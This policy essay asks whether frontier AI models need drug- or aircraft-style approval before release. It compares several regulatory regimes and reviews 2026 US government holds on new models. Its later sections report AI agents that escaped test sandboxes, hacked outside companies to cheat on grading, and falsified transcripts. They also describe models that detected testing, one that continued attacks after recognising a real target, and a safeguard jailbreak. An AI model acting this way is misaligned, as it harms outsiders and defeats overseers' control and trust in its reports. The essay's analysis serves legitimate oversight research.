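Flight-test rules protect the public largely by keeping experimental aircraft away from other people. Under the eCFR's *Flight test areas*, pilots may test aircraft only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, a page from the flight-training company Angle of Attack that reproduces the federal rule, lists further limits. The aircraft must stay in an assigned area until the operator has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous features. The pilot must tell everyone on board that it is experimental and, without special permission, may fly only by day and in good visibility. Airlines can't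 use it to carry paying passengers.

Aircraft makers can approach customers earlier than drug companies can. Once a new aircraft has flown for 50 hours, its maker can get an experimental certificate for sales demonstrations and training customers' crews. A similar AI rule might let a bank try out a new model and sign a contract while it waited to deploy the model. That would reduce the developer's losses, but it would also give developers a reason to race for the first demonstration.

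According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended version of an older type takes three to five. The European regulator allows five years for a large aircraft and can extend this, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. Approval may not come on schedule. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* describes Boeing's struggle to get three long-delayed models approved.

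A long review doesn't guarantee safety either. The FAA reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX for about five years and approved it in March 2017 as an amended version of the earlier 737. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA's experts had tested that software in flight. The case also shows the risk of treating a substantially changed product as an update, a problem that AI regulators would face far more often.

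The FAA relies on manufacturers' own employees for some of its checks. It insists that it has never let companies certify themselves, but in 2022 it adopted a policy to protect these employees from interference by their employers. An AI regulator would probably also need help from developers' employees, since they include many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

Amodei's proposal to treat frontier models much as the United States treats aircraft adopts the idea of outside approval but not the timetable used for aircraft. A government that used a frontier model before the public could buy it would also have a precedent in aviation. American armed forces accept aircraft built to their own requirements, and the FAA can later certify some of them for special civilian uses.

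### Chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a manufacturer has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical for the market. The EPA then has 90 days to decide how risky the chemical is.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) exempts small quantities of a chemical that a company makes only for research. A technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use, and the company must warn the people working with it about any health risks the company has reason to suspect. If anyone uses the chemical for another commercial purpose, the company normally loses the exemption.

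Companies don't need to apply for this exemption, according to the EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*. They can sell the chemical to other researchers, but not to consumers. They must be able to prove that they qualify. This is the least strict research rule of the group, and it works for substances that a competent chemist can contain in a lab.

The 90-day review has worked badly. In 2023 the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the deadline less than 10 per cent of the time. The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, counted 446 chemicals under review in early 2026, of which 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. In its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Beveridge & Diamond put the EPA's backlog at 571 submissions in June and expected the delays to continue.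 Some of the delay comes from the companies. On 1 April 2025, 136 of the 427 notices under review were waiting for them to reply or sign, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

The trouble began in 2016, when Congress required the EPA to make a decision on every new chemical. The agency had previously assessed about a fifth of them and let the rest go to market, so its work increased about fivefold. A new chemical now has to wait until the EPA decides, whereas a drug trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days. If an AI law followed the chemical model, an understaffed agency could unintentionally turn an eight-week wait into a year.

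The EPA figures also show what a market-entry gate does to most products. These are the outcomes of the 2,267 notices that the agency finished handling between June 2016 and April 2025:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sale without restrictions | 777 | 34 per cent |
| Sale with restrictions | 1,001 | 44 per cent |
| The company withdrew the notice | 466 | 21 per cent |
| No sale, at least until the company supplied more evidence | 23 | 1 per cent |

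A court later threw out nine of those 23 refusals. So the EPA hardly ever blocked a chemical outright, but it attached conditions to nearly half. Some of the companies that withdrew may have expected a refusal, though others probably had commercial reasons. An AI regulator might likewise have more effect by requiring better safeguards than by refusing releases.

### Radios, modified crops and driverless cars

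Other laws make the same distinction between research and sale, but draw the line in different places:

| Product | What has to wait | What can go ahead first | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment in the United States | Delivery to ordinary customers | Laboratory tests, trade-show demonstrations and licensed field experiments | Often weeks |
| Genetically modified organisms in the EU | Sale | Contained laboratory work, then field trials with a national authority's consent | 90 days for a field trial, often years for sale |
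| Driverless cars in California | Service to the public | Road tests with a trained driver, then without one | No fixed period |

Radio rules come closest to a pure delay in release. Since 2021 the Federal Communications Commission has let manufacturers take orders from consumers before it authorises a device, as long as they deliver it only afterwards. The commission mainly wants to stop devices from interfering with other people's signals, and a device can do that only when it is switched on.

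The EU is stricter about modified organisms because they can escape and reproduce. Its rules sort laboratory work into four risk classes and require more containment for the riskier ones. A company needs consent to grow a modified crop outdoors even if it has no plans to sell it. Such a field trial is research, but it also releases a living organism into the environment.

A regulator that issues separate permits for each stage of development can move a company back to an earlier stage without ending its research. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, received its permit for driverless testing in October 2020 and its deployment permit about a year later. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco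 street. The department suspended both permits, partly because it said Cruise had misrepresented how safe its cars were, but left the permit for testing with drivers in place.

### The price of a research exemption

These exemptions tend to have similar requirements, although no single law contains them all in their strictest form. The trial is small, such as 80 volunteers or a few flasks of a chemical. Participants are trained or know what they are agreeing to. A laboratory, a stretch of ocean or something similar keeps the hazard away from everyone else. The company usually has to tell the regulator when something goes wrong.

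Anthropic voluntarily handled Mythos Preview in a similar way, widening access in stages and publishing the incidents it found. A law based on the drug rules would have required each of these steps and given someone outside the company the power to stop the process.

The law would also have restricted something Anthropic did freely, which was using an unreleased model for its own work. A company that uses such a model to write its products' code, or to build the next model, is doing more than studying it. Under the chemical exemption, this would probably count as another commercial purpose. Similarly, the holder of an experimental aircraft certificate can use the plane only for its stated purpose, and a drug company can't give its staff an unapproved stimulant to speed up work on the next drug.

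The proposal to delay public release while leaving internal use alone is therefore more permissive than the drug and aircraft laws its supporters cite. They can still argue that AI deserves looser treatment, perhaps because a rival state might otherwise get ahead, but they would have to make that argument without relying on those laws.

AI tests also differ from drug trials in what they can show. A developer can run more trials on a model in an afternoon than a drug company can run in ten years, so sample size is less of a problem. But a model may detect that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial. If a model behaves differently when observed, a thousand clean results may be weaker evidence than blood tests from 80 patients.

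### Where the law controls the laboratory

For some hazards, it would make no sense to wait until a product goes on sale. US rules on Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria, for example, apply whether or not anyone intends to sell anything. A laboratory that wants to keep either one must first register with the government. Its staff need security clearance based on an FBI check, and the laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A hospital laboratory that finds one of these organisms in a patient's sample normally has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to someone who is registered.

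Nobody in the United States may possess plutonium or enriched uranium without government authority, even for research. The Atomic Energy Act directs the regulator to impose only minimum regulation on research reactors so that a wide range of research can continue, but universities still need a licence to run one.

Lawmakers regulate the research itself when a single failure could hurt many outsiders who never agreed to take part. A virus can infect a technician who then takes it home, and a thief can use stolen uranium against people outside the laboratory. An untested drug in a laboratory, by contrast, threatens hardly anybody, because it has to enter a person's body to do harm.

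### Which group frontier models belong to

A frontier model may resemble different hazards at different stages of its life. These comparisons are only rough:

| Stage | Closest precedent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training and storage | Nuclear material, if a thief could do great harm with the model | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original behind |
| Testing in a sealed environment | Test flights over the sea | An aircraft doesn't look for a way out |
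| Internal use | None of the research exemptions | The company relies on the model in its daily business |
| Limited access | Expanded access to unapproved drugs | A mistake can hurt people outside the programme |
| Public release as a service | Approval of a drug for sale | The developer can change or withdraw the model within hours |
| Downloadable weights | Release of a modified organism | Anyone can deliberately alter the model |

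A model's risk depends on its capability as much as on the stage it has reached. The flattering version of GPT-4o was dangerous because so many people talked to it, and it could have done little harm on a server inside OpenAI. The comparison with drugs works well for a model like that, and a market-entry gate covers most of the risk.

The comparison is much weaker for models like the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Those models hadn't been released, so a ban on selling them wouldn't have protected the companies. A model that can do this is closer to a pathogen, because the safety of outsiders depends on how well the laboratory contains it.

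A government could use a gate on sales for some models and controls on research for others. It could leave research on weaker models almost unregulated, as it does with most chemicals, and require security and outside supervision for stronger ones before anyone used them. But it is hard to find out which kind of model a company has. A biologist usually knows that a flask contains anthrax before opening it, but a developer may discover a model's most dangerous abilities only by testing it.

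### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a licence to sell that depends on required experiments. They think AI fits this model badly in several ways. The product is hard to define. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some possible harms, which can spread from one user or system to others. One company may also train a model that a second adapts and a third offers to customers, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval. They think regulators should learn from lighter rules and wait for better tests before requiring approval, but they don't reject it altogether.

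The AI Now Institute (2024), which is critical of the technology industry, thought approval would work best for finished applications. For example, testers of a chatbot that recommends insulin doses know what a wrong answer looks like. The institute doubted that anyone could list the possible harms of general-purpose models in advance, and suggested looking at how governments regulate risk across the whole financial system. But approving only applications would miss some of the worst risks, because somebody who hacks a power grid with a general-purpose model may not use an approved application.

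The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes FDA-style oversight of general-purpose models themselves. Developers would have to show that their models are safe, and regulators would examine the evidence during development as well as at the end. One reason is that a flaw in such a model can turn up in every product that other companies build on it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter design that would apply only to the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment. As at the FDA, decisions would be based on experiments, but requiring approval before training is closer to nuclear licensing. That requirement would also address much of the third camp's concern about what happens inside companies. The paper concedes that governments aren't ready to run such a system, and it lists seven steps that approval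 would depend on, three of them urgent.

The White House briefly considered these ideas. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was weighing an order requiring developers to prove risky models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that technology companies and others in the White House objected, and the order Trump signed in June made government review voluntary.

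People still disagree about whether the order created an FDA for AI. An article in Just Security, which favours compulsory review, argues that the order rejected the idea but set up much of what such a system would need, including a government test for dangerous hacking ability. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which opposes government vetting, thinks the order may have created an FDA for AI in practice. It complains that nobody knows what made the models the government held back too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough.

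The drug system is better on that last point. A company planning a trial can ask the FDA whether the trial's results are likely to meet the standard for approval, and can get an answer before giving anyone the drug.

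## What happened when Washington delayed releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing a standard for them to meet. The officials were worried about hacking and weren't trying to ease commercial competition. Still, this is the closest thing so far to a trial of the proposal, because two leading developers continued their research while they were unable to sell finished models.

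| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI gives about 20 approved companies access to GPT-5.6 |
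| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general sale |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| Early August | The government reportedly finishes its review framework but doesn't publish it |
| 29 September | Six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |

### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

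Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence for new models. It also sets no threshold for other dangers, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

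The 30 days in the order come before release to other trusted partners, although some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no time between release to those partners and a public launch, and that second wait can be longer than the first. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale.

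The order gave agencies 60 days to design this framework, so it didn't exist yet when the government held back the two companies' models.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, said the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody.

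The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. The letter to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

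It is doubtful whether export law reaches this far. Somebody who queries a model over the internet gets an answer but never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. One of the two provisions the letter relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere.

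The government's best reply may be that a rival can distil a model from its answers, so access is almost as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this, because the rules don't treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, finding the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the urgency.

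The facts were in dispute as well. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the government withdrew a product over something customers could already get from other models.

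The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. This early access didn't prevent a dispute three days after the launch, because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

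### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly also phoned Sam Altman with a warning, according to Techopedia.

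OpenAI had already been previewing GPT-5.6 to government officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). During the limited release, the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the model launched publicly on 9 July.

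OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It went along with the process because it thought that was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

### How close this came to the proposal

| | The proposal | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
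|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to wait | Every frontier developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| When the wait begins | Before release | Three days after release | Before general release |
| How it ends | After a fixed time or on a stated condition | When the department was satisfied, after 19 days | When the government was satisfied, after 13 days |
| Internal use | Continues | Barred for foreign staff | Not restricted |
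| Limited access | Continues | Stopped, then restored for some US organisations after 14 days | About 20 approved companies |

GPT-5.6 is a much better test of the proposal than the Anthropic case, which was a product recall and cut off security teams whose access the proposal would protect. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that this loss of access had weakened allies' cyber defences, though it is hard to say by how much.

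Neither case put all developers under the same rule. In the two-firm example, both companies can safely wait because neither can sell first. But in July, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again for eight days while OpenAI was still waiting to sell GPT-5.6 to the public. The summer's events therefore can't show whether companies test more carefully when a rule also binds their rivals, which is the first camp's main question.

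### Did research carry on?

The letter to Anthropic did restrict the use of models inside the company. Its foreign staff needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June, when a second letter exempted them, and to use Fable 5 until 30 June. Anthropic hasn't said how many people this affected or what work it delayed. These staff could still use its other models, but a company that relies on its newest model to build the next one would presumably lose some research time. A rule meant not to slow research would have to avoid wording of this kind.

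New models kept coming despite the delays. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 by 9 August (Willison, 2026), and OpenAI was far enough along with GPT-6 Astra by 7 August to announce that it was slowing the model down. Training of both probably began well before June, so these dates rule out a long stoppage but not a delay of a week or two.

### What the companies did with the time

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Techopedia reports that CAISI confirmed that figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

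The 99 per cent figure was measured, but it covers only one technique, which Anthropic says gave hackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The classifier also inconveniences customers by blocking harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Its value to everyone else depends on whether the original flaw mattered.

Some of Anthropic's other work from those weeks may last longer. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to score "jailbreaks", the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. With such a scale, the government and Anthropic might have argued in June about a score rather than about whether there was a problem. But the four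 criteria don't determine what score should stop a release.

OpenAI's case shows more clearly how much testing 13 days can add. Before the limited release, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip, here an Nvidia A100 or its equivalent) on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. Its safety report for that release and its report for the general release both give this figure. The published numbers therefore don't show any extra testing, although "more than 700,000" could include a good deal of it.

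Automated testing also doesn't need much calendar time, because a company in a hurry can use more chips. Running 700,000 chip-hours of tests takes 13 days on 2,240 chips, or one day on about 29,000. Human testing is harder to speed up. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the full launch, which is almost exactly how long the limited release lasted. OpenAI might have done the same testing without the government's request, either before a later launch or after an earlier one. It hasn't published what the human testers found in those two weeks, so there is no way to tell whether the delay caught a flaw that would otherwise have reached the public.

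### Did rivals slow down?

The technology news site The Stack wrote in June that the race between Anthropic and OpenAI was running "under the caution flag". That was true of those two models, but The Stack gave no figures to show that it was true of the industry. Anthropic launched models more often between July and late September than in the first half of the year.

Only 27 days passed between the letter to Anthropic and the public launch of GPT-5.6, which is too short a period to learn much from. Segreto counts an average of one frontier release every eight days in 2026, so about 3.4 would normally fall in that time. If launches come at random, there is a 15 per cent chance of seeing one or none even when the rate hasn't changed. If the government's actions had halved the rate, that chance would still be only 50 per cent.

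Other developers offer only a weak comparison, even though the government made no public move to hold back Google's or xAI's models. In May it had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Those companies had also just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight. If one of them quietly delayed a launch to avoid the same treatment, it would look to outsiders as if the company wasn't ready.

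### Customers and investors

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on 30 June that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign sales. This was a forecast, and nobody has published a count of customers who switched to a Chinese model because of the delays. The market was uneasy when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both available again by then. Customers who chose Kimi that week may have wanted a model Washington couldn't switch off, or may just have preferred it.

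Anthropic's revenue doesn't resolve the question either. The suspension covered the last 18 days of the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Under the high assumptions used earlier for a 30-day delay, the company would have lost about $0.7 billion. That is a tenth of the quarter's growth, so there could have been a serious loss without it being visible in the total. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

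There is even less evidence about investors, because neither company's shares were publicly traded. Anthropic's estimated value rose by nearly half between May and the autumn, so investors evidently weren't alarmed for long. But they were also reacting to several new models and a great deal of new revenue, and they may have assumed that a delay of a few weeks wouldn't happen again.

At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to complain about the government's actions (The National, 2026). House members raised questions about American competitiveness in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). These letters are good evidence that the delays were unpopular, but they don't measure the harm the delays caused.

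### A voluntary system that companies can't easily refuse

The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that oversight would chill free speech and innovation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank is critical of the administration, but the case for its view is fairly strong.

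Companies now know that if they decline to show the government a new model, the Commerce Department can send them a letter the same afternoon. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly concluded that the risk of national-security scrutiny and reputational harm could make taking part under the June order close to compulsory. The second letter to Anthropic said the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases. When Fable 5 came back, Lutnick said in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Officials who approve a product before it can go back on sale are acting much like a licensing authority.

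The new arrangement differs from an ordinary licensing law, mostly to the companies' disadvantage. A licensing law ordinarily tells applicants what they have to prove and usually gives them a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Anthropic had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

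Outsiders also have less information than before. In June the White House told CAISI, which had published more than 40 evaluations of models, to stop publishing them, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release its unpublished framework, partly because Congress was writing its own rules for frontier models and needed to know what the existing ones were.

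The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test questions classified, because publishing them would help developers train models to pass and might give attackers ideas. It could still publish who has to take part, how long a review may last and how a company can challenge the result.

One complaint is that secret rules favour large firms, which can learn what officials want by talking to them. OpenAI could spare experts to stay in Washington. Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams and significant computing power for testing and research. A start-up with fifty employees can't do either, and it has no published rules to read instead. For now, few start-ups have a model likely to reach the NSA's threshold for hacking ability, so the secrecy mostly disadvantages future competitors.

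Large customers may benefit too. Major American firms and government agencies were the first to get Mythos 5 back, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). When the government helps choose who gets a model early, a small security company can end up competing with a bigger one that has had the better tool for two weeks. A law that allowed limited access during a long wait would make this problem worse, unless it also specified how an organisation could qualify.

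### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies signed what the White House called an accord on "Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

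The reported promises concern how companies supervise themselves, and none requires a waiting period. They could still affect releases, since an auditor who finds a serious flaw gives a board a reason to postpone a launch. But each company would make that decision alone and bear any loss alone, as in the two-firm example. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, which the accord's reported terms wouldn't have required.

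## Risks that arise before release, and the laws that reach them

On 8 July 2026, the day before OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to the public, AI agents inside the company got onto the internet from a test that should have kept them offline. Over the next five days they broke into another company. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about release dates would not have applied to it.

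### What can go wrong inside the company

A company takes on some risks just by possessing a powerful model, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025. Somebody could steal the weights, for instance. The company can't remove this risk by taking the model off sale or telling staff to stop using it, because there is still a copy to steal.

Employees could also misuse the model. They often work with versions that have fewer safeguards. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT point out that staff may also be able to rewrite the model's instructions or connect it to other tools. One person could then cause harm with the model, either deliberately or by accident through a badly written instruction.

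AI agents can do harm that nobody intended. Inside a company, they may be able to read private code, change experimental programs and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

Flaws in one model can pass to the next because AI now does much of the work of building new models. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's estimate that AI generated about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code.

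A few people could also gain a great deal of power from a model that nobody else has, or even knows about. METR gives the example of an image generator that makes convincing fake photographs. People who don't know such a tool exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to doubt what they see.

The third camp worries most about flawed successors and concentrated power, but the best evidence from 2026 concerns agents that did damage during tests.

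### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest account of the attack on it is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which traces the trouble back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models. Their agents were supposed to work alone and mostly offline, but some of the agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

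An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an investigation, closed the holes it knew about and let testing resume. The people leading that response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.

The tests that followed measured hacking ability, so OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on the models its customers use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how OpenAI would grade the test.

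OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and then took part, though some refused.

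The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had got into four accounts on other services. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

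Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI didn't link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, about nine days after they first got into the servers. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company has tuned its monitors since the incident to look for exactly this kind of behaviour.

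The outside investigation also has limits. It covered mainly one week, and OpenAI could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. If a law relies on a company's logs, a regulator will need to know whether the company's agents can alter them.

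OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. This shows how a flaw can carry over from one stage of development to the next, though it isn't quite a case of one model corrupting its successor.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company described significant costs and delays to its research. A release delay of a few weeks might have slowed its research less than this containment failure did.

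### Anthropic's tests and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

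| Model | Damage | What the model did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Put harmful code online that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

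The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes why the models were online, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

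OpenAI paused one of its models after it left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total is a poor measure of how often agents attack outsiders because it includes faked results, which are much less serious than break-ins.

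Nobody knows how many cases companies have not disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs voluntarily, and probably no American law specific to AI required them to.

### What American states require

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a policy explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively."

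They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. As a result, the public can read a company's policy but not what the company found when it applied the policy.

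SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine whether the Hugging Face attack qualified. The law lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm such as bodily injury. The other requires all of the following:

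- The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to make models deceive the company. I think the narrower reading fits the wording better, but the risk of catastrophe would still be hard to prove. A company also has to settle these questions before it knows whether it must report, even though a report is largely meant to help answer them.

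The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

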